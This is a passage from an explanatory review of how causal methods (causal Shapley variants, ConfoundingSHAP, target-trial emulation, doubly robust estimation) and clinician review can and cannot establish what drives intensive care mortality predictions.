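This is the average prediction if someone set the predictors in S to the patient's values and the other predictors changed in response. Setting a predictor changes the variables it affects but not its causes, so the user has to supply a causal graph of the predictors.

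Suppose a model simply outputs a patient's lactate and ignores a score for the severity of shock. Both are measured from their averages, and both equal 2 for this patient. Across all patients, each extra point of shock goes with one extra point of lactate on average. If shock raises lactate, the two orders work out as follows:

- If shock comes first, setting it to 2 raises the expected lactate from 0 to 2, so shock gets 2. Setting lactate then adds nothing.
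- If lactate comes first, it gets 2 and shock adds nothing.

Each predictor's average credit is 1. If lactate instead worsens shock, setting the shock score does not change lactate, so shock gets 0 in both orders and lactate gets 2. The model, the patient and the records are the same in both cases, so the change in ranking comes entirely from the assumed causal direction.

Asymmetric Shapley values, which Christopher Frye and colleagues proposed, use causal knowledge differently. They count only the orders in which causes come before their effects, and they fill in unknown predictors from patients who share the known values. Heskes and colleagues compared the two methods on four graphs. With the numbers above, the credits for shock and lactate are:

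| Assumed relationship | Causal Shapley values | Asymmetric Shapley values |
|---|---|---|
| Shock raises lactate | 1 and 1 | 2 and 0 |
| Lactate worsens shock | 0 and 2 | 0 and 2 |
| A hidden cause raises both | 0 and 2 | 1 and 1 |
| Each raises the other | 1 and 1 | 1 and 1 |

If a hidden cause raises both shock and lactate, the asymmetric version credits shock even though changing shock would not change lactate. Its credits can also be unstable, shifting sharply when the user adds an arrow that has no effect. Suppose a model outputs 1 if a patient has exactly one of two unrelated conditions, each present in half of patients, and 0 otherwise. For a patient with an output of 1, each condition normally gets a credit of 0.25. If the user adds an arrow of zero strength from the first condition to the second, the asymmetric credits become 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second.

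Causal Shapley values can give credit to causes that act through a mediator. In the earlier invented example, heart disease increased deaths only by lowering blood pressure. For a patient with heart disease and low blood pressure, a version of SHAP that breaks the correlation between them gives heart disease no credit. Causal Shapley values assign about 5 percentage points to heart disease and the other 32 to low blood pressure.

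Analysts rarely know the whole causal graph, so Heskes and colleagues let them put groups of predictors in causal order, such as age and chronic illness before the first day's blood tests. The analyst must also say whether correlations within a group come from a hidden common cause or from the predictors affecting one another. This choice can move half of the credit from one predictor to another, as the last two rows of the table show.

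### Learning the graph from data

*Causal SHAP* infers the graph from the records using the PC algorithm, which first links every pair of variables and then removes a link if the two are unrelated after accounting for others. It also works out the direction of some arrows, partly by looking for colliders. A second algorithm estimates the strength of each arrow by regression. The method then calculates Shapley values from the graph, multiplies each by the predictor's share of the total causal effect, and rescales them to add up to the prediction. A predictor with no path to the outcome in the graph gets a value of zero.

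In one simulation, smoking and stress raised the risk of lung cancer and also made people drink more coffee, which had no effect on cancer. Causal SHAP gave coffee a score of 0, while two standard versions of SHAP gave it 1.8 and 2.0, compared with 3.9 and 3.2 for smoking. In the simulation of cardiovascular risk, Causal SHAP came closer to the reference values than the standard versions did, but it scored diet at 0.24 instead of 0.55 and sleep at 2.24 instead of 3.64. The reference values were also SHAP values, calculated from a reduced set of predictors, so they are an imperfect measure of the true effects.

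The researchers also used real data on irritable bowel syndrome and colorectal cancer. They gave a random forest the predictors one at a time, in order of importance, and measured its accuracy at each step. The forest's average AUROCs were 0.859 and 0.627 with Causal SHAP's rankings, and 0.855 and 0.626 with those from Kernel SHAP, a standard version. These differences are much smaller than the variation between runs, about 0.02, and the test measures only prediction.

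Data often cannot determine the causal graph. If the records contained only shock and lactate, the PC algorithm could not determine the direction of the arrow between them, because either direction could produce the same correlation. Other discovery methods can infer a direction by making further assumptions, but the two used in the heart failure study often identified different variables as causes.

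The PC algorithm also assumes that there are no hidden common causes. In Carriero and colleagues' simulation, where diabetes was missing from the data, the algorithm would keep a link between insulin prescriptions and kidney disease, and Causal SHAP could still treat insulin as a cause.

### Explaining the outcome instead of the prediction

Even with a correct graph of the predictors, causal Shapley values and Causal SHAP explain the model's output. Causal Shapley values would assign importance to lactate for changing the predicted risk even if lactate only accompanied the illness that kills patients.

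Martin and Haufe found that causal Shapley values also don't solve the breakfast problem. For the patient with a glucose reading of 140 after a large breakfast, the credit for breakfast changes from about −30 to about −35 percentage points, so breakfast looks even more protective against diabetes. The model still uses breakfast to correct the glucose reading, whether somebody observed that reading or set it.

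In their own method, cc-Shapley, the credit for predictor i in the context of a set S is

E[ Y | X_i, do(S) ] − E[ Y | do(S) ].

Here Y is the outcome, not the model's output. The formula sets the other predictors by intervention but only observes the one being scored. For the same patient, breakfast scores 0 and glucose scores about +17 points. The model's prediction was 13 points below average, so the scores no longer add up to that difference. Martin and Haufe accept this because treating all predictors alike would bring back the misleading credit.

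Researchers tested cc-Shapley on 3,000 randomly generated linear systems with eight predictors each, using an algorithm to infer the causal graphs. When one predictor acted mainly as a collider, observing its value often distorted the estimated importance of another predictor, but setting its value did not. The systems met the algorithm's assumptions, but real records may not. In a separate simulation in which BMI raised the risk of diabetes, ordinary Shapley values made a high BMI look protective, and cc-Shapley corrected this.

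The method needs a known causal graph without hidden confounders, and separate models for each predictor in each context. None of the tests used more than eight predictors, whereas Zhao and colleagues' model had 66 inputs.

Unlike cc-Shapley, do-Shapley also sets the predictor being scored. It gives both glucose and breakfast a score of zero because neither causes diabetes in this graph. Its scores come closest to a ranking of causes, but to calculate them, an analyst has to know how changing each predictor would affect the outcome, which is what readers hoped to learn from the ranking.

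### Which variables distort a comparison

*ConfoundingSHAP* (Brockschmidt, Thies and colleagues, 2026) uses Shapley values to show how much each measured variable contributes to confounding when researchers compare treated and untreated patients.

In the earlier example of a drug given mostly to severely ill patients, the death rate was 20.3 percentage points higher among treated patients than untreated ones. Adjusting for severity shows that the drug would lower the death rate by 3.7 points on average. The bias is therefore 24 points, which is also severity's score if it is the only variable recorded. With several variables, the method adds them to the adjustment in every possible order and averages how much each reduces the bias.

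The method worked as intended in simulations. With 17 variables, it consistently ranked the five confounders highest. In a randomised HIV trial, where no variable should confound the comparison, the scores were close to zero.

Brockschmidt and colleagues also applied it to an intensive care study of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to measure pressures. An acute illness score was among the main confounders of the association between catheterisation and death within 30 days. The result for a patient ID number, which they added as a check, was close to zero.

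A high score means that a researcher should adjust for the variable when studying this treatment, not that changing the variable would save lives. A low score can also mislead, because a variable's contributions may cancel each other out. The method assumes that the records contain every confounder, so it cannot show how much bias an unrecorded confounder causes.

### Emulating a trial of albumin

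To study whether a treatment saves lives, researchers can use target-trial emulation, in which they write a protocol for the trial they would run if they could, then follow it as closely as existing records allow. *Estimand frameworks for causal inference in clinical research and regulatory decision making* (2026) lists the parts of a trial protocol that define the causal question: eligibility, treatment strategies, assignment to them, the outcome, the start and end of follow-up, and the comparison between groups.

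In *Step-by-step causal analysis of EHRs to ground decision-making*, Doutreligne, Struja and colleagues (2025) did this for albumin in sepsis, using data from MIMIC-IV. They chose a question that trials had already answered so that they could check their result.

They first limited eligibility to adults in intensive care with sepsis and at least 24 hours of follow-up. This gave them 3,559 patients who received albumin as well as crystalloid fluids, and 14,862 who received only crystalloids. In *Opportunities, challenges and future perspectives for target trial emulation in critical care*, Reep, Wils and Heunks (2025) warn against eligibility rules that depend on later events. The 24-hour requirement may be such a rule, because nobody knows at the first infusion which patients will meet it.

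The next decision is when to start counting deaths, a point called "time zero". Doutreligne and colleagues started at the first dose of crystalloids, but patients could receive albumin at any time in the first 24 hours of their stay. A gap like this can make a useless treatment look effective, an error called immortal time bias. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients die on the first day. On the second day, doctors give albumin to a random half of the 900 survivors, and 20% of each half later die. The death rate is 20% with albumin and about 35% without it, because the untreated group includes everyone who died on the first day.

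When Doutreligne and colleagues allowed more time for treatment to start, albumin looked markedly better. Reep and colleagues describe one remedy, in which the analyst copies every eligible patient into both groups and stops following a copy once the patient's treatment no longer fits that group's strategy. A death before the treatment decision then counts in both groups. The analyst has to reweight the remaining copies because patients who stay on a strategy may differ from those who leave it.

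The strategies also have to be specific enough for staff to carry out. Reep and colleagues give the example of switching the ventilator mode within a day, or waiting at least a day, once ventilated patients are ready to do some of the breathing themselves. "Lower the patient's lactate" would not qualify, because doctors could try fluids, drugs or surgery, which may affect survival differently. Researchers therefore often have to choose a specific treatment that corresponds to a top-ranked predictor before they can estimate an effect.

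### Choosing the confounders

The albumin patients were sicker in several respects. On the first day, 80% of them received drugs to raise blood pressure, compared with 42% of the others, and their average lactate was 3.7, compared with 2.8. But only 31% were emergency admissions, compared with 57% of the others. A fair comparison has to account for all these differences.

Doutreligne and colleagues used a causal graph to choose which variables to adjust for, mainly those recorded before treatment that affect both treatment and death. Adjusting for a consequence of treatment can remove part of the treatment's effect from the estimate or create bias. A variable that affects only the choice of treatment should also be left out, because including it can amplify the bias from unmeasured confounders.

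The estimate hardly changed when the team left out the drugs patients had received. Leaving out laboratory and other biological measurements, or adjusting only for social and demographic variables, produced a large bias.

A ranking from an ICU risk model is a poor substitute for this graph. A consequence of treatment may appear at the top, and the ranking contains no information about how doctors chose the treatment.

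The two groups must also overlap, so every kind of patient must have had some chance of being in either one. Tjandra, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Machine Learning Is Not a Panacea*, a guide to using machine learning for causal questions in health records, recommend checking this by training a model to predict who was treated. If it predicts treatment very accurately, few patients in one group have comparable patients in the other. A high AUROC, though desirable in a risk model, is therefore a warning here. A low AUROC is reassuring only if the model is well built, because a poor model could miss real differences between the groups.

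### Boosted trees inside the analysis

Boosted trees can help with the adjustment. Tjandra and colleagues explain that many causal estimators can use any prediction model as a component. An analyst could train one CatBoost model on treated patients and another on untreated patients, use both to predict every patient's risk of death, and average the differences. But errors in either model directly affect the estimate.

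When treatment is included in a single model as one more predictor, settings that keep the model simple can shrink the estimate of a small treatment effect towards zero, and boosted trees might hardly split on the treatment at all.

Doubly robust estimators add a model of treatment. Let m₁ and m₀ be a patient's predicted risks of death with and without treatment, and e the predicted chance of being treated. A is 1 for treated patients, and Y is 1 for those who died. The estimated effect is the average over patients of

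m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e).

The last two terms correct the risk models' errors. In the earlier drug example, 80% of severely ill patients were treated, and the drug lowered their risk of death from 50% to 40%. Suppose the risk models wrongly predict 50% with or without the drug, so m₁ − m₀ is 0. The death rate among treated patients is then 10 percentage points lower than predicted. Dividing by e = 0.8 gives −12.5 points, and averaging over all the severely ill patients, 80% of whom were treated, gives −10 points, the true effect. The estimate would also be correct if the risk models were right and the treatment model wrong.

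CatBoost or XGBoost could supply all three predictions. Both can fit curves and interactions, which matters because a model that fits a confounder badly leaves some of the confounding. In Doutreligne and colleagues' study, random forests gave estimates closer to the trial results than logistic regression did, and doubly robust methods gave the narrowest confidence intervals. The study did not test boosted trees.

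The feature importances of these models do not estimate the treatment's effect. For example, importances from the model of treatment would rank predictors by how well they predict doctors' decisions.

### Confounders that nobody recorded

No estimator can adjust for a confounder that is missing from the records and has no good stand-in. Analysts can, however, calculate how strong one would have to be to explain their result. Reep and colleagues suggest the E-value, which for a risk ratio R above 1 is

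E = R + √(R(R − 1)).

For a ratio below 1, the analyst first takes its inverse. If a treatment appears to cut deaths by a fifth, the ratio is 0.8, the inverse is 1.25, and E is 1.81. To explain away the whole effect, an unmeasured confounder would need to be associated with both treatment and death, with a risk ratio of at least 1.81 for each, after adjustment for the measured variables.

Severity of illness could easily be that strong. In the drug example, severe illness was almost eight times as common in treated patients as in untreated ones, and it increased the death rate among untreated patients tenfold. An intensive care study therefore needs good measurements of severity, and a modest E-value should not reassure readers who doubt those measurements.

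Tjandra and colleagues also recommend repeating the analysis with an invented treatment, or with a real one that experts believe has no effect. If the method finds an effect, something is wrong. Passing the test does not prove the main estimate is right, and they advise treating results from observational data as hypotheses.

### How closely emulations match trials

Doutreligne and colleagues found no average effect of albumin on deaths within 28 days when they made suitable choices at each step. This agreed with the combined trials (odds ratio 0.93, 95% confidence interval 0.80 to 1.08). They also found a benefit in patients with septic shock, as one trial had, and in men and people over 60.

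The agreement is encouraging, but the researchers already knew the answer and preferred some estimators partly because their estimates came close to it. They could not have chosen estimators this way for a question without a trial.

Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, compared 106 estimates from emulations with those from the trials they emulated. The correlation was 0.58 overall and 0.83 for the 62 pairs in which the emulation followed the trial's design more closely, so a closer match in design seems to improve agreement. Vart (2026), in *Target Trial Emulation or Target Trial Approximation?*, objects that even the word "emulation" is too strong, because records cannot reproduce random assignment or blinding.

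It is unclear how well these figures apply to intensive care. Only two of the 106 pairs came from that field, and the closer group excluded treatments started in hospital. One reason to separate these treatments is that insurance claims, the most common data source, do not record them. Databases such as MIMIC-IV do record them, so intensive care emulations avoid that problem, but not confounding by indication.

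## What clinician review can and cannot establish

Causal graphs and trial emulations depend on people, many of them clinicians, who know how diseases and treatments affect each other. Researchers also ask clinicians to choose a model's predictors, judge its finished ranking, rate its rules without seeing its answers, or use its explanations while treating patients. Only some of these tasks give clinicians a real chance to find that the model is wrong.

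### Choosing the predictors, then approving the ranking

In *Interpretable Machine Learning Model for Early Prediction of 30-Day Mortality*, Chen, Si and colleagues (2025) trained CatBoost on 1,301 MIMIC-IV patients with high blood pressure and an irregular heartbeat. They started with about 300 candidate predictors, removed those with many missing values, and ranked the rest by how much information each carried about death. They kept 17, and critical care specialists confirmed that each had clear clinical significance.

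In the finished model, the main predictors by SHAP value included a sedation score, the antibiotic cefepime, invasive ventilation and blood oxygen. Chen and colleagues write that the "alignment between data-driven insights and medical logic" supports the model's reliability, but the specialists had already approved every predictor that could appear in the ranking.

If 100 of 300 candidate predictors make medical sense, a random ranking would put sensible predictors in all of the top five places only 0.4% of the time, so a sensible top five would be some evidence that the model had learned something. But if specialists first remove the other 200 candidates, even a random ranking will always have a sensible top five, so that result no longer shows that the model learned anything.

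Early variable selection can also hide which variables are missing from a ranking. Chen and colleagues dropped the Glasgow Coma Scale because staff had recorded it too rarely or inconsistently, although it was among the top three predictors in the Hong Kong model. The sedation score, which also measures how responsive a patient is, then ranked first. A reviewer who sees only the top of the ranking cannot tell whether the coma score ranked low or was left out.

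Yoosoofsah (2024), in *Predicting Extubation Failure in Intensive Care*, chose predictors partly by how popular they were in earlier studies. This is a reasonable way to shorten a list, but it makes later agreement with those studies less impressive, because predictors those studies ignored were less likely to be included.

### Rating rules without seeing the answer

Expert-augmented machine learning asks clinicians for their judgement before they know what the data show. Gennatas, Friedman and colleagues (2019), in *Expert-Augmented Machine Learning*, introduced it with 24,508 cases from MIMIC-II, the predecessor of MIMIC-III, and 17 predictors from common severity scores. The method has five steps:

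1. Train boosted trees to predict death in hospital.
2. Turn the paths through the trees into rules, such as "age over 75, systolic blood pressure below 80 and coma score below 10".
3. Fit a regression that gives most of the rules a weight of zero. Here, 126 rules remained.
4. For each rule, show clinicians the typical values of the patients who meet it next to those of all patients. Ask whether belonging to this group raises or lowers the risk of death, on a five-point scale.
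5. Rank the rules by the clinicians' average rating, and again by the actual death rate. The difference between a rule's two ranks measures the disagreement.

Fifteen clinicians in San Francisco took 41 minutes on average to rate all the rules. Death rates generally rose with their ratings, and the researchers investigated the rules with the largest disagreements.

Clinicians ranked one group of patients with very low coma scores 43 places riskier than the ranking based on their records. The cause was a coding error in which the database gave the lowest possible score to patients with breathing tubes, whose responsiveness staff cannot fully test. Of the 6,493 patients with a tube, 19% died, compared with 28% of the 1,236 patients who had a low score but no tube.

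Another disagreement concerned the ratio of the oxygen in a patient's blood to the oxygen in the air they breathe. A high ratio is a sign of healthy lungs, so clinicians rated patients with high ratios as low risk, but their death rate was higher than expected. The ratio was missing for 54% of patients, and the researchers had filled the gaps with the average, 332.6. Nearly all the patients with missing values had no breathing tube. A rule that required a ratio above 336.67 therefore excluded them, and most of the patients it selected had a tube. Among patients above this cut-off, 13% of those with a tube died, compared with 4.6% of those without one. The model's predictors did not include whether a patient had a breathing tube, so the ratio served as a proxy for it.

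This oxygen ratio ranked first both in a random forest trained to predict death and in the team's analysis of which predictors had driven the clinicians' ratings. Only the ratings of individual rules exposed the problem. A doctor who saw just the finished ranking would probably have approved it, because the expected predictor was at the top.

The clinicians were probably wrong in some of the disagreements. They overestimated the risk for patients over 80 whose other measurements were good, and underestimated the danger of high urea and bilirubin.

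Gennatas and colleagues then removed the rules with the most disagreement. Performance fell on patients from the original dataset, but rose on the same patients after the database's developers had recoded their data, and on new patients from later years. When the team kept only the 53 rules with the closest agreement, performance dropped again.

One suggested explanation is that the clinicians contributed causal knowledge, which stays true when the data change. This may be part of it, but the clinicians were rating how likely patients were to die, not how a different treatment would affect them. A clinician who knows that patients on norepinephrine often die would rate them as high risk and agree with the model, whether the drug helps or harms.

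### Two later studies of expert-rated rules

*Expert-augmented machine learning for predicting extubation readiness* (Digitale, Franzon and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to children on ventilators. Its model predicted whether a child would come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Twenty-five doctors, nurses and respiratory therapists rated the model's 46 rules.

The team divided each difference in rank by the standard deviation of the clinicians' ratings, so a difference counted for more when the clinicians agreed with one another. For example, a difference of 9 places with a standard deviation of 0.29 scored about 31, almost as much as a difference of 19 places with a standard deviation of 0.59.

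The largest disagreement concerned children who had been on a ventilator for only 12 hours. The model ranked their chance of success lowest of the 46 groups, while the clinicians ranked it fourth highest. Both rankings may have been wrong, since none of these children in the training data had come off the ventilator successfully, but 20% and 40% did in the two test sets. The researchers think the clinicians may have assumed that doctors already considered these children ready.

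Removing the three most disputed rules raised the AUROC at a second hospital from 0.791 to 0.799, the highest of seven versions on that hospital's data. Digitale and colleagues consider the gain too small to matter clinically.

The raters were also not fully independent. The model's definition of an unsuccessful outcome included children whose tube nobody had tried to remove, so the model mainly predicted when clinicians chose to try. The raters worked in the same two units, so some of their agreement with the model could reflect shared habits about when to remove a tube.

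Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, relied more heavily on experts. They trained a random forest on second-by-second vital signs from 1,702 patients in Guangzhou and reduced it to 389 rules. Three experts scored each rule from 1 (poor fit with clinical knowledge) to 3 (strong fit). The team removed rules that scored 1 and were in the least accurate third. This criterion could account for at most about 130 of the 209 rules removed, so the rest must have been removed by other criteria, such as excluding rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell.

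A panel of 15 experts then revised the conditions in the remaining 180 rules by majority vote, after looking at the patients who had triggered each one. The three studies compare as follows:

| Study | Raters | Rules | How they scored disagreement | Effect on performance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gennatas and colleagues | 15 | 126 | Difference in rank | Worse on the original data, better on recoded and later data |
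| Digitale and colleagues | 25 | 46 | Difference in rank, divided by the spread of ratings | AUROC from 0.791 to 0.799 at a second hospital |
| Wang and colleagues | 3, then 15 | 389, then 180 | Average plausibility score, combined with accuracy | F1 from 0.52 to 0.56 at the same hospital |

The F1 score combines the share of alerts that were correct with the share of events the system caught. On MIMIC-III patients, the final system scored 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original forest at its best F1 setting. But its typical warning came 20 minutes before the event instead of 40, and it caught slightly fewer events. The team also readjusted the rules' thresholds after the panel's changes, which may explain some of the improvement.

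Plausibility scores are weaker evidence than the blind ratings in the other two studies, because asking clinicians whether a rule fits medical knowledge encourages them to look for a reason it might. In the study by Wang and colleagues, experts had also helped decide which episodes counted as events, so clinical opinion shaped both the outcome and the rules.

### Explanations at the bedside

A clinician who uses a model with patients has a different task, which is to notice when a particular prediction is wrong. A 2023 experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in *JAMA* tested whether explanations help with this. According to The Hospitalist, the researchers randomly assigned 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states to see AI predictions with or without explanations. Each participant assessed nine written cases of acute respiratory failure for pneumonia,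 heart failure and chronic lung disease.

Patient Safety Learning's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) reports that clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points with a standard model and explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points with a deliberately biased model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) reports that it still fell by 9.1 points when the biased model came with explanations. The explanations therefore did little to help clinicians notice the bias.

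A more recent review, *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), similarly concludes that almost all types of explanation change how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad. It describes one experiment in which explanations made lay people more likely to follow the AI uncritically, whereas experienced physicians were better at resisting incorrect advice.

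A 2026 review of explanations for medical images, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of the studies it covered (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of the eight, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy unaided and 87.7% with AI predictions. Adding explanations to the predictions raised accuracy to 88.5%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

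Less experienced clinicians may benefit more from a model's explained recommendations. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested a system that recommends insulin doses and explains them. With its help, junior doctors chose doses more accurately and senior doctors' accuracy hardly changed, but both groups felt more confident.

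He and colleagues had three experts repeatedly review these explanations, and added constraints until the explanations matched accepted medical knowledge. The constraints applied to how the explanations were calculated, not to the model that recommended the doses. If that model had learned something wrong, the constraints could have hidden the mistake from the doctors who were supposed to catch it. Later agreement between the explanations and expert opinion is unsurprising, because the team had adjusted the explanations to produce it.

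Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, accept that users are prone to bias and recommend better training. They compare the problem to the misuse of p-values, which has not led researchers to give up significance testing. They also argue that explanations are easier to check for health records than for images, because a glucose reading has a clear meaning and a highlighted patch of pixels may not. This difference is a good reason not to apply the results of imaging studies directly to ICU risk models. But the oxygen ratio in MIMIC-II also had a clear meaning to clinicians, and the model used it differently.

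The order in which clinicians see information may also matter. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) followed a team developing a system to predict cerebral palsy in infants. The clinicians wanted to examine the child themselves and then compare what they had seen with what the model had used. The developers had expected them to want details of the model's inner workings. Similarly, *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites earlier research in which users often followed wrong suggestions unless the software made them stop and think.

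### What clinicians can catch

Clinicians know how records come about, which a model cannot learn from the values alone. They can ask when staff enter a value, why a doctor would order a test, and what happens to a measurement when a patient is sedated. These questions can expose several kinds of error:

- **Leakage and wrong time order.** An intensive care doctor would notice a predictor that nobody could know on the first day, such as the total length of stay.
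- **Coding errors.** A group of deeply unconscious patients who mostly survive should make a clinician suspicious, as it did with the coma scores in MIMIC-II.
- **Treatment markers.** Chen and colleagues recognised that cefepime probably predicted death because doctors give it for serious infections.

Clinicians can prevent some of these errors before training. Digitale and colleagues predicted each child's status 12 hours ahead because staff start preparing a child before they remove the tube. A model that predicted the next hour could have learned to detect those preparations.

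Clinicians can use the same knowledge to draw a causal graph. For cefepime, a clinician could draw one arrow from severe infection to the drug and another from severe infection to death. They could add kidney function, because it affects the dose doctors choose. Each arrow is a claim that others can dispute, which makes it more useful than a general statement that the ranking looks sensible.

Clinicians can draw a causal diagram, but its arrows do not show how large the effects are. In Chen and colleagues' data, 63% of the patients who died had received cefepime, compared with 24% of survivors, an odds ratio of about 5.4. A clinician can say that infection explains much of this association, but cannot tell from experience whether fully adjusting for infection would leave an odds ratio of 1.3, suggesting harm, or 0.8, suggesting benefit. Estimating that requires measurements of how ill the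 patients were and an analysis like those in the previous section.

### Finding a story for every result

Confirmation bias is the tendency to accept evidence more readily when it fits existing beliefs. In intensive care, doctors can reconcile almost any predictor with what they already believe, because serious illness affects most organs and they can usually think of a mechanism.

Chen and colleagues found in a SHAP analysis that higher blood oxygen was associated with a lower risk of death, which makes sense because failing lungs cannot supply enough oxygen. Their second method showed a dip in risk near 100 mmHg, which they note matches the usual treatment target. Yet patients who died averaged 99 mmHg, while survivors averaged 160. If medical knowledge can explain both patterns, its agreement with either one is weak evidence that the pattern is causal.

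A plausible mechanism can add little evidence that a predictor is a cause. Suppose 20 of 100 high-ranking predictors are causes of death. Reviewers find a convincing mechanism for 19 of these causes, but also for 64 of the 80 other predictors. Of the 83 predictors that pass the review, 19 (23%) are causes, compared with 20% before the review. If the reviewers had accepted only 8 of the non-causes, 70% of the predictors that passed would have been causes.

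A successful trial and a plausible mechanism both supported intensive insulin treatment, but the later NICE-SUGAR trial contradicted the first trial's result. A mechanism that a reviewer thinks of after seeing a feature-importance ranking deserves much less confidence.

Reviewers can also reject something true because it surprises them. In the example, one of the 17 predictors they rejected was a cause. The clinicians in San Francisco underestimated the risk from high bilirubin, so deleting every disputed rule would have removed information about who was likely to die. Expert-augmented models have this weakness because they reduce the influence of rules that clinicians doubt. Digitale and colleagues acknowledge that some of their model's rankings may have been more accurate than the experts'.

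A disagreement is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate. The team can check the coding, the missing values and the timing, then look for the same pattern at another hospital. If the pattern holds up in these checks, clinicians may learn something from it, although confounding could still explain it.

### A stronger way to run a review

A research team could make clinician review more informative by recording judgements before anyone sees the results, and by measuring how often reviewers accept nonsense. One possible procedure is:

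1. Recruit clinicians who did not choose the predictors or build the model, preferably from other hospitals. Have them work separately.
2. Before showing them any results, ask whether higher values of each predictor go with more deaths, fewer deaths or neither. Ask separately whether changing the predictor by a named treatment would change the number of deaths.
3. Prepare a list that mixes the model's real top predictors with decoys. A decoy could be a predictor from the bottom of the ranking, or a real one with its direction reversed. Tell the clinicians that the list contains decoys, but not which entries they are.
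4. Ask them to judge whether each entry is plausible and to give a reason.
5. Publish the acceptance rates for real entries and decoys, the agreement between clinicians, and what the team found when it investigated each disagreement.

A clinician who predicts in advance whether each predictor goes with more or fewer deaths can be shown to be wrong. Someone guessing at random on ten predictors would get at least nine right only about 1% of the time. Even a perfect score would show only that the clinician knew which patients tend to die, so the question about treatment has to be separate.

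Decoys show how strongly a favourable review supports the model. If reviewers accept 9 of 10 real predictors, the model looks convincing, but much less so if they also accept 7 of 10 decoys. If reviewers could not tell real predictors from decoys, a difference at least this large in the model's favour would arise by chance about 29% of the time.

Agreement between reviewers also needs a correction for chance. Suppose two clinicians each call 80% of entries plausible and agree on 70% of all entries. They would agree on 68% even if they answered at random at those rates. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, divides the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here it is (0.70 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.06, where 1 is perfect agreement. Even high agreement would not rule out that the reviewers all share a false belief.

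None of these studies used the whole procedure. Gennatas and colleagues and Digitale and colleagues came closest to following the first steps, because their raters judged the direction and size of each group's risk without seeing the model's output. Digitale and colleagues also used the spread of the ratings in their scoring. Neither study included decoys or questions about what a treatment would change. He and colleagues had experts name the most influential predictors for individual patients. In 10 cases, they also showed doctors shuffled, false explanations without warning them. This was the closest any study came to a decoy test, but it involved insulin doses for patients with diabetes, not a ranking from an ICU risk model.
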